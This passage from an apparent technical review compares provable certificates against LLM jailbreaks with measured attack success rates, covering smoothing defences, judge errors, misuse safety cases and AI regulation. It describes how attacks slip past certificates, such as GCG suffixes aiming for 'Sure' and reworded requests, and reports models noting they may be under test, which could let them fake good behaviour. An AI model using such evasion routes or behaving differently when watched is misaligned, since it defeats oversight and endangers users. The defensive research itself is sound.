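The radii depend heavily on the threshold. Averaged over three of the detectors, the radius for masking falls from 1.64 tokens at the published threshold to 0.89 at 1% and zero at 10%. It is zero at 10% because, under the formula with $b = 0.1$, one replaced token can reduce the guaranteed share to at most 0.1, even for a perfect detector.

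A low threshold requires a lot of computation and may produce false alarms. For a prompt exactly at the threshold, a live system would need about 65,000 noisy copies for a 95% chance that the detector flags at least one. A harmless message would be rejected if the detector wrongly flagged one in 20,000 of its copies. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold by testing harmless prompts, but they say this does not give an independent estimate of the false-alarm rate. Their certificates used a million copies per prompt at 99% confidence, and all the experiments together took about two weeks on eight Nvidia H800 processors.

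The ceiling and the floor are still far apart. At the published threshold with $b = 0.25$, the setting used in the suffix experiments, the masking formula allows a radius of at most seven tokens. The floor for 20 changed tokens is therefore 0%, while the attack puts the ceiling at 80%. The comparison is rough because the attack test counted the chatbot's refusals, whereas the certificate covers only the detector's verdicts. The attack also replaced nothing in the request, and replacements are the changes the certificate covers.

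#### Attacks that aim for one opening word

Chen and colleagues also describe a certificate for the chatbot's reply. Many automated attacks, including GCG, search for a string that makes the model begin with "Sure", because a model that has started to agree usually continues. If the operator can prove that the first word will not be "Sure", those attacks fail. This guarantee does not cover attacks that aim for a different opening. The radii in the table apply whatever opening the attacker aims for, because they certify the detector, not the reply.

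### Certified semantic smoothing

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger radius and, unusually, gives both an attack success rate and a certificate for the same defence. The method, Certified Semantic Smoothing, makes copies of the prompt, hiding a random part of the user's text in each but leaving the operator's template intact. The model refuses or accepts each copy, and the majority determines the outcome. Ordinary models do badly on text with missing parts, so Cheng, Yang and colleagues first train Llama-3-8B to recognise harmful requests from fragments.

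In the main configuration, each copy keeps 70% of the user's tokens. Cheng and colleagues report that the success rate of GCG fell from 84.2% for the unprotected model to 1.2%. They also report an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens and a certified accuracy of 94.1%, which is the share of test prompts for which the system gives the right verdict and the proof guarantees it.

The paper contradicts itself on both certified figures. Its results table gives a certified accuracy of 89.4%, and the 94.1% in the same row is the accuracy on harmless tasks. Another table gives a median radius of 8 tokens for this configuration and a certified accuracy of 73.5% at a radius of 5. The certified figures also vary with the attack, from 88.7% for one algorithm to 90.1% for another, although a certificate for a plain prompt should not depend on any attack.

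A more serious problem is that the proof ends with a stricter condition than the theorem states. Let $\rho$ be the probability that a copy hides all the changed tokens. The theorem requires the majority's lead, the difference between the two sides' shares of the vote, to exceed $1 - 2\rho$. The last line of the proof requires it to exceed $2(1 - \rho)$, which is higher by 1.

If an attacker changes one token and each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, the changed token appears in 70% of the copies. In the worst case, all of those copies vote for the attacker, who wins. Here $\rho$ is 0.3, so the proved condition requires a lead of more than 1.4, but a lead cannot exceed 1. The proof therefore cannot certify even a radius of one token in the main configuration.

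The reported radii would be impossible even under the theorem's weaker condition, which requires the share of copies that might vote the other way to be smaller than $\rho$. With eight changed tokens, $\rho$ is at most $0.3^8$, or about 6.6 in 100,000. The experiments used 100,000 copies at 99.9% confidence. Even if all of them voted the same way, one could only conclude that the dissenting share is below 6.9 in 100,000. The largest possible radius would therefore be seven tokens, which is below both the reported median and average.

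The approach could still give a valid certificate if each copy kept far fewer tokens. With 10% kept, the proved condition allows a radius of up to six. But the model then answered only 34.2% of MMLU exam questions correctly, compared with 67.9% when each copy kept 70%.

The low attack success rate does not depend on the theorem, so it is still evidence about GCG and the two other attack algorithms tested.

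### Changes outside the radius

Each certificate covers only one kind of change. Erase-and-check covers added tokens, and Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the harmful request itself for future work. If an attacker adds six tokens and also replaces one word of the request, none of the shortened texts is the original request, so the proof no longer applies. Chen and colleagues' certificates cover replaced tokens but not inserted or deleted ones. One extra token at the start of a prompt moves every later token by one place, which can count as a replacement at almost every position.

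The alterations these certificates cover are also small. SmoothLLM's average radius of 3.84 characters is shorter than many English words. Many jailbreaks wrap a request in a story or role-playing instructions that run to hundreds of tokens. Erase-and-check covers these only if $d$ is at least the number of added tokens and the procedure allows for tokens added before the request.

A freely rewritten request is outside any such radius. "How can I hide income from the tax office?" and "Suggest ways for my earnings to escape the Revenue's attention" ask for the same thing but have hardly a token in common. A certificate for the first gives no protection against the second, however well the filter handles junk strings. This is a serious gap for an operator who worries about off-topic use, since the disguised questions in *OffTopicEval* were rewritten in just this way. (A domain certificate has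 no such gap, because it limits the response whatever the prompt.)

A larger radius would not solve the problem, because the number of changed tokens is a poor measure of the change in meaning. Chen and colleagues describe a request that is harmful only because it combines a dangerous action with a target. Replacing two tokens can make it harmless, and a detector that still flagged it would be wrong. They reviewed the 50 AdvBench requests by hand and estimated that, on average, a request keeps its harmful meaning under any replacement of up to 2.12 tokens. The certified radius for GPT-4o, 2.02, is already close to that average.

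An operator who discovers a rewritten request can add it to the list of known prompts and certify it too. The new certificate covers changes of a few tokens to that wording, but the attacker can rewrite the request again.

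## Why the two kinds of number cannot be compared directly

A chatbot with a domain certificate of $10^{-7}$ may be easier to misuse than one with an attack success rate of 2%, even though the first number is 200,000 times smaller. This is because the two numbers apply to different prompts and different events.

### Six numbers and what they count

The table compares six numbers that an operator may come across. A whole-set limit is an upper bound on the probability that the model produces any output in the forbidden set, and it holds for every prompt.

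| Number | Prompts covered | Event counted | Who decides what is bad | Main assumption | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot rate | Those the testers tried | A single response is bad | The judge | Test attacks resemble real ones | Too low for better attackers, too high if the judge raises false alarms |
| Any-of-K rate | Those the testers tried | At least one of K responses is bad | The judge | Real attackers get about K attempts | The same, but false alarms add up over attempts |
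| Statistical certificate | Random draws from a declared distribution | A trial fails | The judge | Draws are independent and the distribution stays the same | Usually above the true average, too low for attackers outside the distribution |
| Domain certificate | Every prompt | One particular forbidden response appears | Whoever compiled the test list | The list represents the forbidden set | Too high for each listed response, often far too low for the whole set |
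| Whole-set limit | Every prompt | Any forbidden response appears | Whoever defined the forbidden set | The conditions of the proof hold | Too high |
| Certified radius | Known prompts with a few changes | The filter misses the altered prompt | The filter | Attackers make only the kind of change covered | Too small for changes of that kind |

The entry for statistical certificates applies when the certificate bounds the failure rate. Yeon and colleagues bounded the rate of correct behaviour instead, so their error is in the opposite direction. They also report a variant in which a trial counts as correct if the agent eventually picks a suitable tool and makes no unsafe call before that. The same agent can have quite different certificates under the two rules, just as its one-shot and any-of-K rates can differ.

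Reading a limit as a measurement is also a mistake. Chaudhary and colleagues give lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe answer to each of ten prompts, with and without jailbreaks. For the first prompt, Llama-3.2 (3B) had a lower limit of 0.60 with jailbreaks and 0.21 without, and an upper limit of 1 in both cases. The true probabilities could therefore be in either order, but reading the lower limits as measured rates would suggest that the jailbreaks made the model safer. The upper limits are more informative for some of the other prompts. With jailbreaks, Qwen3 (4B) had an upper limit of 0.21 on three of the ten, so its answers to these were very probably unsafe at least 79% of the time.

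A certified radius depends on the prompts as well as the filter. Chen and colleagues also certified prompts that repeated each harmful request several times. With the same Llama-3-8B detector and a quarter of the tokens randomly replaced, the average radius rose from 1.06 tokens for one copy of the request to 6.62 for five. The radius also depends on the amount of computation. Chen and colleagues calculated that using 10,000 noisy copies per prompt instead of a million would reduce the average radius for masking from 1.64 to 1.39 tokens, although the system would be no weaker.

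### System A: a tiny limit and an easy attack

Suppose a chatbot's forbidden set consists of a million differently worded plans for tax fraud. The same prompt makes each plan most likely, and given that prompt, each has a probability of exactly $10^{-7}$. The domain certificate is therefore $10^{-7}$, and no better proof could lower it.

An attacker who has this prompt does not care which plan he gets. His chance of getting one of them in a single attempt is

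$$10^6 \times 10^{-7} = 0.1$$

and his chance of getting at least one in 50 attempts is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{50} \approx 0.995$$

An attacker who uses this prompt has a better than even chance of succeeding within seven attempts. Testers who used it would report that about 10% of single attempts succeed, and that 50 attempts produce at least one success about 99.5% of the time. Both rates and the certificate would be correct.

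The certificate would be the same if each plan had its own worst prompt and that prompt produced no other plan, but the attacker's best chance in a single attempt would then be one in ten million. With a million forbidden responses, a domain certificate of $10^{-7}$ is therefore compatible with any worst-case success probability up to 10%, and the operator cannot tell from the certificate where in that range the system's probability lies.

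### System B: no successful attacks and no protection

In system B, testers try 1,000 attacks and all of them fail. One prompt they did not try produces the same tax-fraud plan every time. The measured attack success rate is 0, but the only valid upper limit on the probability of that plan across all prompts is 1.

Even if the 1,000 attacks were random draws, the resulting statistical certificate of 0.3% would not rule out such a prompt.

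A domain certificate would reveal the problem with system B if the plan were on the test list, because the limit for that plan would have to be 1. But suppose the untried prompt produces a plan every time, with the wording drawn from a billion equally likely ones. The domain certificate could then be $10^{-9}$ and the measured attack success rate would still be 0, both excellent results, even though an attacker who finds the prompt would always get a plan.

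### Conversions that are valid

Some of these numbers do limit others. The rates in the table below are true rates, meaning those that unlimited test runs with a perfect judge would give.

| Known | What follows |
|---|---|
| Whole-set limit $\delta$ for every prompt | One-shot rate at most $\delta$, any-of-K rate at most $K\delta$ |
| Domain certificate $\varepsilon$ | Chance of getting any of $n$ listed responses at most $n\varepsilon$ per attempt |
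| Average failure rate at most $p$ for a declared distribution | Any-of-K rate at most $Kp$, if every attempt comes from that distribution |
| One-shot rate $a$ | Any whole-set limit must be at least $a$ |
| Any-of-K rate $b$ | Any whole-set limit must be at least $b/K$ |

The whole-set limit is the most useful starting point because it holds for any list of goals and any attacker within the threat model. If $\delta$ is one in a million, an attacker with 392 attempts succeeds at most 0.04% of the time.

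A domain certificate can be converted into a limit on the attack success rate only for a specific list of texts. If a company wants to protect 20 confidential texts and has a certificate of $10^{-9}$ for each, the chance that a single attempt produces one of them word for word is at most 20 in a billion, and the chance over 1,000 attempts is at most 20 in a million. The certificate gives no such limit for paraphrases of those texts.

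The conversion for a declared distribution covers only attempts whose prompts are drawn from that distribution. After 1,000 clean trials, the 0.3% limit on the failure rate becomes 15% for 50 attempts. The 15% limit applies to someone who repeats a randomly drawn prompt, because each repetition has the same average probability of failing. It doesn't cover an attacker who changes the prompt after reading the answer, because he is no longer drawing from the distribution.

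As the last two rows show, an attack success rate can rule out a certificate but cannot prove one. An average cannot exceed its largest member, so if attacks succeed 2% of the time on average, at least one prompt succeeds 2% of the time or more, and any whole-set limit below 2% is false. Similarly, OpenAI's figure of 8.5% within 15 attempts for GPT-6 Astra would rule out a limit below about 0.6% per attempt for the system in that test, if the figure is accurate. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* calculates proved lower limits on harm for single prompts, and such a limit can also rule out a whole-set limit, without any attack.

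But no attack success rate, however low, gives an upper limit that holds for every prompt. System B is the counterexample. Even if the testers ran a million attacks instead of 1,000, one untried prompt could still work every time.

#### From single prompts to a rate

*BEAVER* (2025), which describes the verifier that Chaudhary and colleagues used in their email test, shows how results for single prompts can support a claim about a whole distribution of prompts. A prompt counts as risky if the verifier proves that the probability of a bad output is above some threshold. The prompts are drawn at random, and each pairs a request with an adversarial system prompt. The number of risky prompts in the sample gives a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on their share of the distribution. In tests of secure code, that share was at least 27% for every model tested and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.

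A result of this kind implies a minimum attack success rate. Suppose the threshold is 10%, so at least 27% of prompts produce bad output more than 10% of the time. The average one-shot rate is then above 2.7%, and the any-of-50 rate is nearly 27% or higher, because almost all of those prompts succeed at least once in 50 attempts.

The lower limits cannot rank the models. In the email test, the five models' confidence intervals overlapped, and *BEAVER* concludes that no model could be said to leak less than the others. The same caution would apply to attack success rates, but few come with an interval.

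#### From a radius to a rate

An average certified radius does not convert into an attack success rate, but the share of prompts with at least a given radius sets an upper limit on that rate. If 80% of known harmful prompts have a radius of at least three tokens, an attack that changes no more than three tokens can get at most 20% of those prompts past the filter.

An average radius of two could mean that every prompt has a radius of two, in which case no attack that changes a single token succeeds. It could also mean that half of the prompts have a radius of four and half have a radius of zero, in which case such an attack might succeed half the time. Anyone who publishes an average radius should therefore also publish the share of prompts at each radius.

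### An imperfect judge and a nearly perfect system

Suppose a system's proved whole-set limit and its true rate under attack are both $10^{-9}$, and the testers' judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses. The judge-error formula then gives an expected attack success rate of about 1%, ten million times the true value. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would flag about ten responses, although the chance that any attempt really succeeded is at most one in a million. The any-of-50 rate would be about 39%.

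The certificate is correct here and the measured rate is wrong, but a reader who saw only the two numbers would probably conclude the opposite. If a second, independent judge with the same error rate checked every flagged response, the measured rate would fall to about 0.01%, which is still 100,000 times too high.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) corrects attack success rates for false alarms by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are really harmful. In one comparison, the usual method would have ranked an attack called BoN first, but BoN had the lowest rate after the correction. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. This works well when precision is moderate. For example, if half of flagged responses are harmful and the judge's mistakes are independent, five flagged responses include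 at least one harmful one 97% of the time.

A judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are real successes, depends on how often attacks succeed, so a figure measured on a weak model cannot be reused for a strong one. A judge that catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 1% of failed ones has a precision of 91% if the true success rate is 10%, but only 8% if it is 0.1%. The judge would not help with the certified system, where at most about one flagged response in ten million is real. For a system with a very low certified limit, people have to read the flagged responses themselves, and they should expect to find nothing.

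### When a successful attack refutes a certificate

A successful attack refutes a certificate only if the certificate rules out such a success or makes it extremely improbable. In system A, an attacker with the worst prompt needs about ten attempts on average to get a tax-fraud plan. His success doesn't refute the certificate, which allows each of a million such plans a probability of $10^{-7}$, or 0.1 in total.

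Testers who want to challenge this certificate have to choose the exact text in advance. If the certificate is correct, the chance that they receive a plan they named, word for word, within 1,000 attempts is at most one in 10,000, so receiving it would give them good grounds to reject the certificate. They can also look for repeats, because the chance that any plan appears twice in 1,000 attempts on system A is at most about 0.5%.

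With VALID, an auditor who has access to both models can take any response that the system returned, recalculate its probability under each model, and check whether it passes the test. A single response that fails is enough to show that the software is not doing what the proof assumes.

Only new draws from the same distribution can provide evidence against a statistical certificate. Suppose the certified limit is 0.3% and another tester draws 1,000 fresh prompts from that distribution and sees 12 failures. If the limit were correct, a result this bad would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests. The original sample may have been unusually lucky, or the system, the distribution or the judge may have changed since. A new jailbreak is not evidence against the certificate, because it was not drawn from the distribution.

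For altered prompts, what a counterexample shows depends on whether the proof involves chance. Suppose the filter in erase-and-check always gives the same verdict on the same text and flags a plain request. If the system is set to handle ten added tokens but accepts that request with six added at the end, the program has a bug. Each certificate from Chen and colleagues, however, holds with 99% confidence for its own prompt. They certified 50 prompts without correcting for the number, so if the errors were independent, the chance that at least one certificate is wrong could be as high as 39%. One counterexample among the 50 would therefore not show that the method is unsound.

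#### False assumptions and events outside the scope

Some attacks show that one of a theorem's assumptions is false without disproving the theorem. For example, Kumarappan and Mehrotra say that the assumption behind SmoothLLM's original guarantee rarely holds in practice. The theorem is still true of any attack string that behaves as assumed, but an operator who relied on it is no better off than if the proof had been wrong.

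Many attacks do not test what the certificate guarantees. A reworded request is outside every certified radius, and a tax-fraud plan padded with health advice may have a limit of 1 under VALID, so the model can produce it without violating the certificate. Such attacks are still a problem for the operator, and testers should report them as gaps in what the certificate covers. The certificate's author should not respond by defending the proof, because the testers are not disputing it.

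#### When a proof fails

A failed proof does not show that an attack exists either. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) looks for weaknesses in guardrail classifiers, which label text as harmful or safe, without writing any attack prompts. It describes harmful text as regions in the classifier's internal representation and tries to prove that the classifier gives the right label throughout each region. Even classifiers that had resisted attacks well mislabeled parts of some regions.

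The ranking by proof differed from the ranking by test. The classifier based on Llama-3.1-8B had the best test score, an AUC of 0.9937, which means it would rank a random harmful text above a random harmless one 99.4% of the time. It was also the hardest to enclose in such regions. *Beyond Red-Teaming* also fitted a statistical model to the internal representations of harmful text. At the threshold the paper treats as optimal, it could certify the right label for 90% of this modelled text with the GPT-2 classifier, 80% with the Llama classifier and 55% with the BERT classifier. A more pessimistic threshold raised coverage a lot, but a threshold that catches more harmful text normally blocks more harmless text too.

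*Beyond Red-Teaming* correctly concludes that attack tests alone cannot replace verification. System B, for example, would pass any test that missed its one bad prompt. But a failure region is a set of internal states, and there may be no prompt that produces any of them. So although BERT's certificate leaves out 45% of modelled text, this does not mean that its attack success rate is 45%.

### A fair joint test

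To compare a certificate with an attack success rate, an operator has to make both describe the same event in the same system. A joint test could go as follows:

1. Fix the system, including the model, the filters, the temperature and the longest response allowed.
2. Write down a rule that decides for any response whether it is forbidden, and use it for both the certificate and the judge.
3. Choose an acceptable false rejection rate, such as 5% of legitimate answers, set all thresholds to meet it and leave them there.
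4. Choose a number of attempts, $K$, and calculate a limit on the probability of at least one forbidden response in $K$ attempts.
5. Let attackers who know how the safeguards work make $K$ attempts at each goal, and have people check the apparent successes.
6. Report both results, with a confidence limit for the attack test and the judge's two error rates.

Response length must be held constant because it affects both numbers. In Emde and colleagues' medical experiment, the off-topic answers were much shorter than the medical ones, which made them relatively probable for reasons unrelated to their subject. When Emde and colleagues matched the lengths, the certified limits separated the two groups much better. Length may also affect the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Mazeika and colleagues in which measured attack success rates fell as the tested model wrote more tokens,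 and suggest that judges may make different mistakes on long and short answers.

The written rule matters because a few responses can determine a worst-case limit. In their experiment with computer science news, Emde and colleagues found that meaningless strings, such as a repeated place name, had the highest probabilities under both models. They therefore reported the 99.99th percentile of the probabilities in this data as the maximum. This is reasonable if the strings are harmless, but a rule written in advance would have excluded them openly and let the researchers report the true maximum for the remaining responses.

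Without a fixed false rejection rate, a developer could report each number from the setting where it looks best. For example, VALID's 1% false rejection rate and $10^{-5}$ domain certificate came from different thresholds, so advertising them together would combine results from two different systems.

The attack test should include plain repetition of the unaltered request, which Chouldechova and colleagues found to be a strong baseline. They also recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and attack method, and they warn that mistakes in a test's design are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the testers recorded the data in great detail. Testers running a joint test should therefore keep every response as well as the final score. The operator can then calculate the certified limit for each forbidden text that the attackers obtained. If many of these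 limits are high, the test list behind the domain certificate did not represent what attackers can get.

#### Reading the two results together

Let robustness be the share of goals for which all $K$ attempts fail. Attacks give an upper bound on robustness, and proofs give a lower bound. Suppose the system has a whole-set limit of 0.1% for every prompt and the attackers get 50 attempts at each of 500 goals. Each attempt fails with probability at least 0.999, so the lower bound is $0.999^{50}$, or about 95%. If the attackers achieve ten of the goals, the upper bound is 98%. The operator then knows, apart from sampling error, that the best possible attack on these goals would leave robustness between 95% and 98%.

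If the attackers achieve 40 goals instead, the ceiling is 92%, which is below the floor. This conflict is visible only when the two numbers are considered together. Chance is unlikely to explain it, because even the best attack should achieve only about 24 goals. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000 could explain the difference, because over 50 attempts per goal it would count about 5% of the unachieved goals as successes. If people read the responses and confirm the successes, the certificate's conditions do not hold.

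#### What can be tested jointly now

A joint test is possible now in some narrow cases. For a short list of confidential texts, VALID's limits add up to a useful total, and attackers can try to extract the same texts. For added strings of limited length, erase-and-check gives a certified detection rate, and attackers can try to get past the same filter with strings within that limit.

For an open-ended forbidden set, VALID has no useful whole-set limit, so an accurate report would put the floor at zero and leave the domain certificate out of the comparison. The results of Chen and colleagues do not provide a joint test either, because their ceiling and floor count different events. Chen and colleagues describe a certificate for the chatbot's answers that would solve this problem by passing each noisy copy of the prompt to the chatbot, having a judge assess the answers, and bounding how far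 the share of safe answers could fall. They expect this to be difficult in practice, and they certified the detector instead.

### Which number misleads more

Critics of certificates can point to system A, where a limit of one in ten million sounds like the chance of a failure. Even Emde and colleagues recommended a per-response limit to an operator who wanted at most one failure a year from a whole set of responses. A certified number may also look best when the safeguard has stopped working. In Chen and colleagues' tests with added padding, the average radius for masking rose from 3.87 tokens when the system masked 10% of tokens to 12.35 when it masked half, and became infinite when it masked all of them. With full masking, the detector receives only the first ten tokens of a request, so later text cannot change its verdict. Chen and colleagues warn that an infinite radius can be misleading,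 because a short addition may change what the request means.

Such certificates are mathematically correct, but the usual defence that readers misunderstand them does little to justify the way people present the results. An operator wants to know how likely the chatbot is to give someone a tax-fraud plan, and a limit on one wording of the plan can understate that probability by many orders of magnitude. A limit on the whole set of such plans could only overstate it, but no available method provides a useful one for a chatbot that writes long answers.

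Nasr and colleagues re-tested published defences and showed that low attack success rates had misled people in practice. A low rate also becomes less reliable with age, because attackers keep learning after the test is done. A certificate that covers every prompt stays valid as long as the system does not change. However, an attack test measures the event the operator cares about, since it counts a tax-fraud plan in any wording as a success, and it runs on the complete system, including any bugs.

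If the operator can list the forbidden responses, the certificate is the better evidence, because it covers every prompt and its limits on those responses add up to a meaningful total. If the forbidden set is open-ended, a low any-of-K rate against people who know the safeguard and have time to attack it is stronger evidence than a low domain certificate. These testers may have missed the one prompt that works, but they would have found the problem with system A.

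## How developers, auditors and regulators use the numbers

Developers of the leading general models justify a release with test results, expert judgement and monitoring after launch. Certificates play almost no part in this, and no major AI law requires one.

### What system cards offer as evidence

Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5.5, the *System Card* (2026), mostly compares the September 2026 model with earlier ones. In single-request tests, Opus 5.5 gave a harmless response slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on tests about biological weapons but worse on those about surveillance and influence operations.

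Anthropic also reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This is much more reassuring if hundreds of skilled attackers tried for several months than if ten people tried for an afternoon.

OpenAI reports similar evidence for GPT-6 Astra, including refusal rates and attack success rates over repeated attempts. Neither company's main findings include a proven limit on misuse outputs.

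Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the safety filters of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, blocked about 55% fewer requests in early testing than those of Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, most of the blocks that disappeared were probably false alarms. But a weaker filter would also block fewer requests, so an operator would want to see the missed-attack rate alongside the number of blocks. Three outside organisations, including the UK AI Security Institute, tested the underlying model before release.

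Someone then has to decide whether the results are good enough. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data but still decides on "vibes" whether a new model has crossed a risk threshold. He thinks most of these judgements are good, and he agrees with the one on biological weapons, but he wants to know what higher score would have changed it. His complaint is fair, because a test can hardly count against a release if nobody has said which result should block it.

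### Safety cases and official guidance

A safety case presents that decision as an argument others can check. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. An inability safety case is an argument that the model cannot do the dangerous task. A control safety case is an argument that safeguards keep attackers from using a dangerous capability the model has. Both are meant to show that the risk is "tolerably low", a much weaker claim than a proof that misuse cannot happen. OpenAI also called for safety cases in September 2026.

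The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, sets out five steps for developers in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. The developer states what the safeguards have to achieve and against whom, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans further assessment after release, and argues that all of this is sufficient. The guidance does not require a proof or a particular attack success rate. A developer could submit either as evidence but would have to explain why it was enough.

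### From hours of attack to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through a safety case for a hypothetical developer whose assistant, without safeguards, could help a novice cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The safeguards include refusal training, filters on prompts and responses, identity checks, account bans and rewards for people who report jailbreaks. The developer wants to show that the expected harm the assistant adds per year is below a threshold fixed in advance.

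The estimate needs four things:

1. **Effort.** Experts write a set of harmful requests that an attacker would need answered. Skilled attackers, paid according to their success, try to get the answers, and a grader compares each answer with what the unprotected model would have given. For each attacker, this produces a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. The developer adds time for account bans, which a separate team of attackers measures.
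2. **Number of attackers.** Experts estimate how many people a year will make a serious attempt and how long they will keep trying.
3. **Harm.** Experts estimate how likely an attempt of a given length is to succeed, with the unprotected assistant and with none at all, and how much damage a success would do.
4. **Speed of response.** The developer simulates a sudden failure of the safeguards and checks whether it could react before the risk passed the threshold.

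The first three combine into an expected annual harm

$$R = a D \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where $a$ is the number of attempts per year, $D$ the damage per success, $f(t)$ the distribution of the time attackers will invest and $p(t)$ the probability that an attempt of length $t$ succeeds. The developer calculates $R$ for the protected assistant and for a world without the assistant. The difference is the harm that the assistant adds.

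The safeguards enter the calculation only as a delay. Suppose an attacker can put $Q$ requests a day to the unprotected assistant, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days, and that getting them past the safeguards takes another $E(r)$ days. Then

$$p_{\text{protected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{unprotected}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right)$$

so the attacker has the same chance of success as before but reaches it later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

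In an example with invented numbers, fifty people a year make an attempt, and each has a 2% chance of succeeding if they complete the necessary work.

| Situation | Days of work needed | Attackers who persist that long | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected assistant | 20 | 60% | 0.60 |
| Protected assistant | 120 | 5% | 0.05 |
| No assistant | 200 | 1% | 0.01 |

The protected assistant adds 0.04 successes a year. If each success does £100 million of damage, the added harm is £4 million a year, which the developer can compare with the threshold.

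The attacker's time is what matters, so the calculation includes no attack success rate. A safeguard that fails in 10% of attempts is nearly useless if an attempt takes a minute, but it may be adequate if the attacker loses an account with every failed attempt and needs a week to replace it.

Developers already collect some figures like these. Mowshowitz quotes a biology exercise in which graders estimated that reproducing the participants' reports without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But the participants included specialists, so these figures are weak evidence of how much time a novice would save.

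#### One month to respond

The hypothetical developer promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. To test whether this is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulate the release of a universal jailbreak, a simple method that works on any request. With their example parameters, the risk takes three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still have a lot of work to do after the safeguards fail. So the developer has time to repair the safeguards or, in the worst case, restrict access.

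The simulation assumes the jailbreak does not change how many people make an attempt. This seems optimistic, since a widely publicised jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month is too slow if the harm takes a few days, and they leave such cases for future work.

#### The weakest assumptions

Most of the method's inputs are expert judgements, and Clymer and colleagues call it a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They suggest erring on the side of caution, but warn that too much would raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. Unlike a test result alone, the method lets a critic see which guess matters most and replace it.

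The argument also requires the model to behave the same way in tests as in deployment. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues thought this was a safe assumption, partly because models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. That assumption is harder to defend now. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than Anthropic's other recent models to write that they might be in a test. According to Anthropic, this makes the models' behaviour in deployment harder to predict. If a model refuses more often when it detects a possible test, the test will overstate the effort a real attacker needs.

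### What a certificate could replace

A limit $\delta$ on the probability that a prompt produces any answer in the forbidden set would replace most of the work of measuring attackers' effort. If the limit holds for every prompt, even the best attacker needs at least $1/\delta$ attempts on average for each forbidden answer. With $\delta = 10^{-4}$ and a cap of 100 attempts a day, the average time is at least 100 days for one answer and about 27 years for 100 answers. The developer would no longer have to argue that its hired attackers were as good as real ones or simulate a universal jailbreak, because no prompt could exceed the limit.

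The developer would still need to test its identity checks and bans, because someone with a hundred accounts could cut the 27 years to about 100 days. It would also have to keep the certified safeguards running and prevent anyone from stealing the model.

No available method gives such a limit for an assistant that writes long answers. The existing certificates could support smaller parts of the argument.

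| Claim in the safety case | Certificate that could support it | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| The filter misses few attacks of a known kind | Statistical certificate | New kinds of attack |
| A jailbreak stays blocked after small edits | Certified radius | Larger edits and complete rewording |
| The assistant does not reproduce certain documents | Domain certificate, with the limits added up | Paraphrases and requests for a few words at a time |

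The second row corresponds to a test that Clymer and colleagues propose. When someone finds a jailbreak, the developer makes several edited versions of it, gives them to different attackers and measures how well its patches work. A certified radius would cover every sufficiently small edit.

The remaining inputs concern people and institutions, such as how many people want to cause harm, how long they will persist, how much damage they would do and whether staff will react within a month. The developer cannot derive these from a theorem about a language model, so a certificate could make one part of the risk estimate very reliable while the total remained a guess.

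### What the law requires

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist outsiders who try to change their use, outputs or performance, including with inputs designed to make the model err. The provider must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. The article does not require a proof of resistance to attack or an attack success rate.

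High-risk uses include hiring, credit decisions and emergency triage. A restaurant's ordering bot is not high-risk, and the status of a health chatbot depends on its intended use. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most such uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers have to evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including by running and documenting adversarial tests to find and reduce systemic risks. This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. A documented attack test will usually produce an attack success rate, so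 Article 55 comes closest to requiring one, but it sets no maximum rate.

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when its governor signed Senate Bill 315 in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the annual audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, and that neither California nor New York requires them.

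The auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, for example by publishing and implementing a safety framework and releasing the required reports. The law doesn't set a level of misuse risk for the auditor to check. If a company promised in its own framework to keep the attack success rate below 1%, the auditor would presumably have to check whether it did, but a company can avoid that check by making less precise promises.

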